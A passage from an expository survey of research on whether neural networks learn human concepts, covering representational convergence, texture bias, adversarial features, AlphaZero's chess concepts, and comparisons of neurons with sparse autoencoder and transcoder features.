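Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with a closer match to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the descriptions were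 cut to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Skill at arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with similarity, perhaps because photographs have little to do with arithmetic.

Herbst and colleagues also put the low scores in context. With good captions, some separately trained vision and text models scored above 0.3. CLIP, a well-known model whose two halves were trained together to match pictures with captions, scored lower than they did. Two models of the same type scored about 0.5. A score of 0.3 is therefore substantial on this measure. But these tests used only 1,024 items at a time, so they mostly support agreement on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues accept.

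### Why agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Two networks can match because they share a bias that people lack. For example, image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. In the five-item case, a second vision model with the same layout as the first would score a perfect 1 against it, but both would score only 0.6 against a person who grouped the animals as the language model does.

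Networks are likely to share habits because they have so much else in common. Most use similar architectures and learn from photographs, text and code that people made. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human abilities, and that designs suited to existing hardware are more likely to succeed. Any of these could produce convergence even if the world's structure contributed little. They could also make networks resemble people for the wrong reason, since a model that predicts English captions has to learn English speakers' categories whether or not those categories are natural.

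*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of the same worry, that the Platonic hypothesis doesn't explain what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. For example, two networks that both respond to lawns as well as dogs could agree perfectly, and it might take a comparison with people to reveal the mistake.

The comparison works well for colour. Huh and colleagues took 20 colour words and arranged them by the similarity of a language model's activations for them. They made a second arrangement from pixels, treating colours as similar if they often appear within four pixels of each other in photographs. Both roughly reproduced the arrangement that people perceive, although neither method used human judgements of similarity. However, colour has only three dimensions, and human vision strongly influences which colours people name and how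 cameras record them.

Objects give a more mixed result. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. They worked out which properties best explained the choices, then did the same for choices calculated from an image classifier's activations. People relied mostly on what the objects were, such as animals or food. The network had some properties of this kind, but it relied much more on visual ones, such as shape and colour. It could therefore often make the same choice as a person for a different reason.

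Language models do not have this visual bias, but they also match people better on broad categories than on finer distinctions. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues used 1,049 items from 34 categories that psychologists had tested on people decades earlier. The models' representations grouped the items into roughly the human categories, but were much worse at reflecting how typical of its category people find each item. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that agreement between pictures and text was mostly about broad categories.

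Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to remove the differences. They trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust several vision models already trained on large collections of images. The adjusted models agreed with people more closely, and were also better at learning new categories from a few examples and at coping with unfamiliar kinds of image. The improvement on other tasks suggests that human categories capture something useful about the world, as natural abstraction predicts. But the vision models had not learned that structure from the images alone.

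## The view that networks learn concepts people do not have

Categories other than human ones may also capture something useful about the world. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its output, whether or not people could see or name it. Some researchers therefore expect networks to rely partly on real, useful patterns that people do not use. They usually accept that networks also learn some human concepts.

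### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For a picture of a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Many researchers had assumed that such classifiers recognise objects mainly by shape, as people do.

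The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, using a program that redraws one picture with the surface of another. The original pictures came from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the experiment could classify them correctly. People saw each combined image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

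| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture is a good clue in ordinary photographs. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70% of the time. To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%, so the bias toward texture came largely from the training data.

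Standard image classifiers still rely more on texture than on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary vision models mostly followed texture on a new set of images in which shape and texture conflict, while models trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates the development of human sight, which also produces shape-based models. No single figure for reliance on texture applies to all current models, because it depends heavily on training.

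The shape-bias score can also mislead because it leaves out wrong answers. A network that gave 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 wrong ones would score 80%. The borrowed texture also fills the background in the original images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing it there raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted images did, so some of the gain from that training may come from ignoring the background. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that in some images the supposed texture contains outlines of the object it came from.

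Texture bias is weak evidence that networks learn concepts people do not have, because people have words for textures such as fur and elephant skin. It mainly shows that networks and people give different weight to clues that both can use.

### Patterns too faint to see

Adversarial examples are better evidence. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of these alterations work by changing patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

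"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

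A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose a picture consists of 3,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. Dog pictures have a fixed pattern in which each value is 0.01 higher or lower than average, and cat pictures have the reverse pattern. Each value also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so any one value is almost useless for telling dogs from cats. But if a network averages how well all 3,000 values fit the dog pattern, the random variation shrinks to about 0.004. The network can then tell dogs from cats more than 99% of the time, but changing each value by only 0.02 toward the other animal's pattern would reverse its answer.

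Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain patterns like this:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Change the photograph's label to "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, which look mislabelled to people.
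5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats. The researchers chose target classes at random in one version of the experiment and gave each class a fixed target in the other, so that all the dogs might be labeled "cats".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a selection of ImageNet classes |
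|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is more convincing, although its scores are lower, because a network that learned from visible features would learn to label dog shapes as cats and would misclassify ordinary photographs of dogs. With random targets, the alterations may add a little visible information about the new class, and a later analysis found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy.

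Different networks may also learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Not every adversarial example depends on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, so the useful patterns may partly reflect how people gathered or processed the pictures, but the networks still used them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation of such a network cannot be both faithful to it and meaningful to people.

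### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from photographs and labels that people chose, but AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves to guide its search.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined each concept as a formula that calculates a number from a position, for example to show whether a player has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. They took some formulas from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that assesses positions using rules written by people, and wrote another 116 themselves.

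For each concept, they fitted linear probes to the network's 20 layers, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised probes that drew on many of them. For concepts with a range of values, the score was:

*r*² = 1 − (the probe's squared error ÷ the squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, the score was above 0.75 after ten layers of a well-trained AlphaZero network. Probes also detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. A second AlphaZero, trained separately, developed in much the same way.

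This is good evidence that the game itself favours some human chess concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But the probes show only that these concepts can be read from the network. Several others, especially ones about pawns, were hard to read from any layer, although the penalty on the probes may have kept them from detecting some. McGrath and colleagues note in the later journal version that Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read as AlphaZero grew stronger.

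Some of the probes' errors also had a pattern. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's assessment. In all 12 where the probe was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out an immediate capture because Stockfish's search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to account for it. An imperfect probe score may therefore mean that the network's concept differs slightly from the formula's.

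### New concepts for grandmasters

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers specify in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that were missing from human play:

1. Run AlphaZero's search from a position, and record its preferred line of play and some worse ones.
2. Find a direction *v* along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the worse lines at every step, so that *v·h*⁺ ≥ *v·h*⁻. Here *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations for the better and worse lines. Many directions may qualify, so choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to involve few neurons. For concepts that a good plan avoids, reverse the inequality.
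3. Keep the direction only if another AI agent can learn from it. After studying positions that illustrate the concept, the agent has to play similar positions better.
4. Keep it only if it contains information that is present in activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from activations for human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

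| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but judging by the percentages, each player appears to have attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round. If so, the gains were five, three, two and one puzzles, and the smallest could easily be luck. Because all four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, the study can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone. From their comments, the players also seemed to understand and appreciate AlphaZero's plans, which is further evidence of learning.

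In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and begins regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

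A chess player could describe each of those moves in familiar terms, so the new knowledge may be mostly about when to make them. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero does not share them. Three of the grandmasters solved some of the puzzles before any teaching, so a concept missing from human games may still be partly present in human minds.

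### How the two chess results fit together

AlphaZero can have many human concepts and also some that people lack. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts, while Schut and colleagues filtered out whatever human games already contained. In the first study, concepts usually became no easier to read after about the tenth layer. The second study concentrated on the 19th layer and a later one that helps choose the move, because activations there varied in more directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games. The network may compute familiar concepts first and then combine them in unfamiliar ways.

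Another chess model shows a similar change with depth. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. Their best probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with about 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers describe the late representations as alien.

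A simpler explanation is that the late layers select a move and have discarded information that is no longer useful, as late layers in image classifiers often do. Failing to find a human concept in a layer doesn't show that the layer contains a non-human one. Schut and colleagues have better evidence because they extracted particular directions and tested whether others could learn from them.

### Freiesleben's case for both kinds of concept

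In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and one of AlphaZero's concepts would become human once a grandmaster could use and explain it.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. His evidence for human concepts includes an experiment combining probing with steering, which showed that an image classifier used the colour red to recognise fire engines. For non-human concepts, he relies mainly on Ilyas and colleagues. A network might identify a sweater by a fine texture that people ignore because other features are easier to see from a distance. He speculates that useful non-human concepts outnumber human ones,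 but nobody has a way to count either.

He is much more sceptical that single neurons store these concepts. To count as storing a concept, a neuron must respond to it and must matter for tasks that need it, which ablation can test. In one ResNet, Network Dissection matched as many as 37 neurons to "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing neurons associated with a class usually reduced recognition of that class fairly little, by about 8% on average, although one class lost 50%. In other experiments, training a network to have less selective neurons could even improve its accuracy.

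This is a strong argument against the claim that image classifiers have one neuron per concept. It is weaker against the claim that most neurons have one main function, because 37 neurons could each detect a different aspect of an aeroplane. Freiesleben also wrote before the 2026 experiments on language models, which tested what neurons do as well as what activates them.

### New words for machine concepts

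If networks have concepts that people lack, describing those concepts in existing words may hide the difference. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. A useful new word would be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

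As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. This shows that a new word can help someone control a model, but since people already understand length and variety, it doesn't show that a new word can teach anyone a machine's concept. The grandmasters learned from examples, without new words. A name for AlphaZero's regrouping plan might help them discuss it, but would mean little to someone who had not studied the positions. Tools that describe activations in words have the same problem.

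### Concepts people could not learn

People may be able to learn concepts they lack, and the chess results are evidence for such learnable concepts. After the teaching, the grandmasters still missed between 42% and 58% of the new puzzles, but a short course with a few examples is a poor test of what people can ever learn.

People understand ultraviolet light without seeing it, so they may be able to understand the faint patterns in photographs that nobody can see. Anyone who follows the arithmetic can understand the invented dog pattern. People may also have some sense of what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that machines had given to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. But a vague resemblance might be enough for a correct guess, so the result does not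 show that people understood the patterns.

A stronger candidate would be a concept that depends on thousands of quantities and has no shorter description. A person could calculate it on paper but could not think with it. To show that a network has such a concept, researchers would need to find a feature that the network uses and other networks can learn from examples, then show that people fail to learn it even after long and varied teaching. None of the experiments on images or chess did this.

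The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce physics solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He also thinks new tools could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Teaching people what computers find may be harder in physics than in chess, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and scientists need to explain their methods to one another.

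## Whether neurons or learned features fit human concepts better

Researchers looking for human concepts in a network can search its neurons or the directions found by a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each has done better in some direct comparisons. The results conflict partly because some studies use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of an MLP block, while others use it to mean a coordinate of the vectors that pass between blocks.

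### Hidden units and block outputs

Each number that an MLP block adds to the residual stream is a weighted sum over all the block's hidden units and, unlike them, has no nonlinear step of its own. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with SAE features had used these outputs as the "neurons". They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with both the outputs and the hidden units.

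The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, it should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked units by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the most influential ones and mean-ablated the rest. If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, then:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the kept units − *m* with none) ÷ (*m* of the whole model − *m* with none)

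Faithfulness is 0.9 if the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every unit ablated and 3.6 with only the kept units. About 200 hidden units brought faithfulness close to 1, which is roughly the number of SAE features needed. Circuits made of outputs had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of hidden units. The hidden units matched the SAE only after the researchers adopted a better way of estimating influence, so using outputs and using the earlier method had both made neurons look worse.

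The units in a small set need not each represent a concept. Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 influential neurons. They picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the model's answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence about that neuron, but most of the 257 were not selected.

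### Transcoder features that match neurons

An SAE reconstructs one layer's activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. The transcoder uses many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output. Researchers often replace MLP blocks with transcoders when tracing a model's computations because they expect the blocks' own neurons to be too polysemantic.

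A neuron also looks for something and adds something, so researchers can compare the two directly. For a gated neuron with input *x* and weights *g* and *u*, the activation is approximately as follows when the gate *g·x* is large:

(*g·x*)(*u·x*) = ¼[((*u* + *g*)·*x*)² − ((*u* − *g*)·*x*)²]

The input therefore lies mostly along *u* + *g* when the activation is strongly positive, and mostly along *u* − *g* when it is strongly negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted these two cases as separate units. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions closely match those of one neuron.

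In 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features were generally uncommon in early layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, because they fire so often. Some neuron features had already appeared in other research. The 28 neurons that perform addition in Llama-3.1-8B had matching transcoder features, and ablating these cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of eight features in Gemma 3 4B that responded to particular positions in a line of text, seven followed the response of a single neuron.

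The other features seem to depend more on how the transcoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random weights. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two with a million features each still shared only 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 units. The researchers also measured how well each transcoder's response to small changes in its input matched that of the real block. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Its neuron features alone did equally well, and the rest scored about 0.05.

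These results suggest that much of what transcoders reliably find was already in the neurons. Whether neurons fit human concepts as well as transcoder features do depends on how strongly they are active. In an automated test of how distinct each unit's examples are, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

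Transcoders were also much better at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the experimenters chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to 0% for the chosen neuron. Yet the neurons averaged 0.988 on a standard measure of detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A neuron can evidently help distinguish a phrase from other text while responding mainly to something else.

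### What people recognise in pictures

People have compared neurons and learned directions more directly in image classifiers, where the directions have generally done better. Colin and colleagues ran three online experiments with 481 participants, using both kinds of unit from two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a neuron or direction and had to recognise what they had in common, then identify the same pattern in new images. They did this more reliably for learned directions, especially in deeper layers.

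ResNet50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 only when the experimenters compared learned directions rather than neurons. They attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, which would make its neurons a poor guide to what the network represents.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* likewise found that people were better at picking out the unshuffled sequence of images for AlexNet's principal components than for its neurons. Both sets of experiments tested whether people could see a visual pattern, which is easier than deciding whether a unit responds only to that pattern.

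Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked people to predict activations as well as name what caused them. They used two strongly active SAE features from DINOv2, a vision transformer, and gave participants two tasks for each:

1. **Explain.** Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation, and described what the feature responded to.
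2. **Simulate.** They then marked the squares of ten new photographs with the activations they expected. Five of these photographs activated the feature strongly, and the other five were random.

The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Sixteen people gave usable answers, and most recognised that one feature responded to branches and the other to water. They averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model given only written captions of the squares scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. People can therefore agree on a feature's name but disagree about where it is active, which is a reason not to rely on naming alone.

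The researchers used the language model to compare neurons with learned features, and participants did not see any neurons. The "neurons" were the coordinates of DINOv2's activations, which are closer to the coordinates of a residual stream than to hidden units.

| Units in DINOv2's final layer | Average score on bird photographs |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.28 |
| Standard SAE | 0.35 |
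| Matching-pursuit SAE, which adds features one at a time | 0.35 |
| TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features | 0.16 |

Two types of SAE did better than the original coordinates and one did worse, so the result depends on the type of learned feature. The original coordinates scored higher than the standard SAE on a different measure, based on the similarity of the images that activate a unit. The standard SAE was also barely sparse, with about half of its features active at a time.

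### Representational atoms and elementary meanings

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, proposed two criteria for choosing units, which can be applied before anyone asks what the units mean. Fidelity is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that the units can reconstruct. Stability measures how far different combinations of units remain distinguishable. If no more than *K* units are active at once, a sufficient condition for distinguishing every combination is:

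largest overlap between two units < 1 ÷ (2*K* − 1)

With two active units, the limit on overlap is 1/3. Directions in the toy model's pentagon overlap by as much as 0.81, well above this limit. With 50 active units, the limit is about 0.01.

Large collections of units rarely meet this condition in every case. Hu and colleagues therefore keep a share *q* of the pairs, dropping those that overlap most, and the same share of the inputs, dropping those with the most active units. The stability score is the largest *q* for which the condition holds, so a perfect score is 1. They also adjust the measure of overlap to suit the layer's geometry.

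In a comparison with published SAEs, the hidden units of MLP blocks had high fidelity but low stability. Their high fidelity is expected, since the block's output is the sum of what they add. The SAEs were usually more stable but lost information. On Wikipedia text, for example, two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had average fidelities of 72% and 76%.

Neurons have low stability partly because of how the score counts them. Under the paper's definition, a neuron is active unless its activation is exactly zero, which it rarely is for gated neurons. If all 14,336 hidden units in a block of Llama-3.1-8B were active, the permitted overlap would be only 1/28,671. Tigges and colleagues removed most of the weak activations in another model with little effect on its predictions, so neurons might look much more stable under a score that ignored weak activations.

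Hu and colleagues then trained SAEs that ignore weak activations, whether positive or negative, and called the resulting directions atoms. Across several language and image models, the SAEs had average fidelities of 86% to 97% and stabilities above 98%. When they compared different types of SAE, more stable features tended to have more consistent meanings, with a correlation of 0.71.

To compare atoms with human concepts, they used HowNet, a dictionary in which experts describe words and names in terms of elementary meanings called sememes. They used 2,135 sememes, each of which applied to at least two dictionary entries. They put the entries through three language models and recorded which ones activated each atom. For each sememe, they then looked for the atom whose entries matched it best. The score, called F1, combines the atom's precision and recall, the two measures used earlier for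 the dog neuron:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Only about 1% of the sememes matched a single atom. On average, the best single atom scored 0.31 to 0.35. Its precision was 0.62 to 0.69, but its recall was only 0.23 to 0.27, so it typically covered about a quarter of the sememe. When a search program added atoms one at a time to improve the match, the average score rose to 0.78 to 0.82. Most sememes needed more than six atoms, and the average was 54 to 62. The table gives examples from Gemma 2 2B.

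| Sememe | Entries in HowNet | Atoms combined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 8 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Morning | 113 | 40 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Bacteria | 371 | 109 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Day | 761 | 166 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| District | 1,076 | 49 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The one extra entry for Malawi was "Kwacha", the country's currency. Some other apparent mistakes were also reasonable, because HowNet's labels are incomplete.

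Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer-grained than human concepts and that networks build human concepts by combining atoms. The low recall of single atoms supports the first claim, but the size of the SAEs may explain some of that low recall. The SAEs in this test had about 143,000 to 147,000 features per layer, more than the roughly 123,000 dictionary entries they were trained on, so they had enough features to divide a broad category into many small groups.

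The evidence for the second part is weaker because the search could choose small groups from millions of atoms across all the layers, so it might assemble a category that the network does not use. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spread over more layers did not score higher, but this does not rule out lucky matches. Searching for random sets of entries of the same sizes would be a better check. Hu and colleagues also ran the HowNet test only on atoms, so it does not show whether neurons would match sememes better or worse.

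### What sparse autoencoders lose

The way researchers report an SAE's errors can make it look more accurate than it is. A common measure, "loss recovered", compares how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with how much it rises when the activations are set to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and it rises to 3 with the reconstruction and to 13 with the activations set to zero. The SAE has recovered (13 − 3) ÷ (13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss, but a rise from 2 to 3 still makes a good model much worse.

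In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suggests asking how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. The best result he knew of came from a 16-million-feature SAE that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. With that SAE inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. He guessed that for most SAEs the figure would be between a hundredth and a tenth, or lower. These are rough estimates for an earlier generation of SAEs, and they apply to the residual stream, which can't be described neuron by neuron instead.

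Accurate reconstruction would not prove that the features were real either. *StefanHex's Shortform* replaced each activation with the centre of a cluster of similar activations. This method explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as standard SAEs, without assuming that activations are sums of concepts.

SAE features can also fail to activate on some examples of the concept they seem to represent. Chanin and colleagues described one cause, absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a network has one direction for words beginning with S and another, perpendicular to it, for the word "short". When the word is "short", both are active at a strength of 1. An SAE with the same two directions incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ for this word. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between them, that feature alone can reproduce the activations at a strength of √2, for a penalty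 of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours this version, in which the "begins with S" feature does not activate on "short" even though it activates on other words beginning with S.

Someone who named the feature from its strongest examples would have no reason to expect this exception. Absorption is a particular problem for human concepts because many of them are nested, like "dog" within "animal". It affects some learned dictionaries more than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that it did not appear in their transcoders by default.

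Simple baselines have also been hard to beat. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did no better than logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders and found that neurons did at least as well as transcoder features on every model. Arora and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform SAEs.

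These baselines have an advantage because people specify which concept they should detect. An SAE learns its features without labels, and can still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. But if it had a clean feature for each concept being tested, that feature should do about as well as a trained classifier. The results suggest that SAEs often lack such features. Neurons have the same weakness, since Shone and Dunlap found that trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

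Bushnaq also doubts that any single list could contain all the features a model uses. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals as points in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model respond to "elephant", while others respond to "large", whether it describes an animal or a house. Either the animals or the attributes would describe the activations completely, so a list of both would count everything twice. But if the list had only animals, a part that responds only to "large" would seem to depend on 1,000 different features, and if it had only attributes, a part that responds only to "elephant" would seem to depend on 50.

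### Superposition only in the residual stream

Linda Linsefors has proposed that superposition may occur in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, which would reconcile the two sides. Researchers would then need learned directions to study the residual stream but could study MLP neurons individually.

The sizes of the two spaces make this plausible. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 MLP blocks with 14,336 hidden units each, or about 459,000 units, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output directions can be perpendicular to one another. If most neurons have a distinct meaning that later layers can use, the residual stream must hold many more meanings than it has dimensions. This is also consistent with the neuron features in late layers and with the much larger circuits that Arora and colleagues needed when they used block outputs instead of hidden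 units.

One supposed example of superposition in MLP neurons has also become less convincing. A toy network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with a strict division. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, SAE features were far easier to interpret than the 512 MLP neurons. *Some additional SAE thoughts* also notes that the features SAEs find in MLP activations seem to be spread over many neurons. Some of that spread may come from the SAE rather than the model, as the unstable transcoder features suggest. That explanation is less likely for a case Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B. When the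 model translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, none specific to red, but transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did represent red specifically.

The image classifiers are another problem for the proposal if it is meant to apply beyond language models. AlexNet and VGG16 have no residual stream, yet in both networks people found learned directions easier to understand than neurons. Their layers are much narrower than the MLP blocks of large language models, so each neuron may have to represent more concepts.

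A weaker version of the proposal fits the evidence better. Superposition is probably common in the residual stream and less common among MLP neurons, especially in the late layers of large language models. Even there, neurons seem to be too few or too broad for some narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons. In one of them, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's strongest example contained the target phrase 20.1% of the time, compared with almost never in ordinary models.

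## Whether the concepts are in the network or in the interpretation

Comparisons between neurons and learned features assume that the network contains the concepts researchers find in it, which is not always true. To look for a concept, a researcher needs examples, a tool such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and someone to judge the results. Any of these can introduce a concept that the network never learned. A powerful enough probe can learn to recognise dogs from a layer that only passes on the pixels. An SAE can pick up a pattern that was already in the text. People who read ten sentences in a row will often see a theme in them.

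The usual check is to repeat the analysis where there is no learned concept to find, for example on a network with random weights or with random labels. If the results are much the same, the original ones were poor evidence of what the network had learned.

### Probes that learn the answers themselves

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a verb. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

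| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

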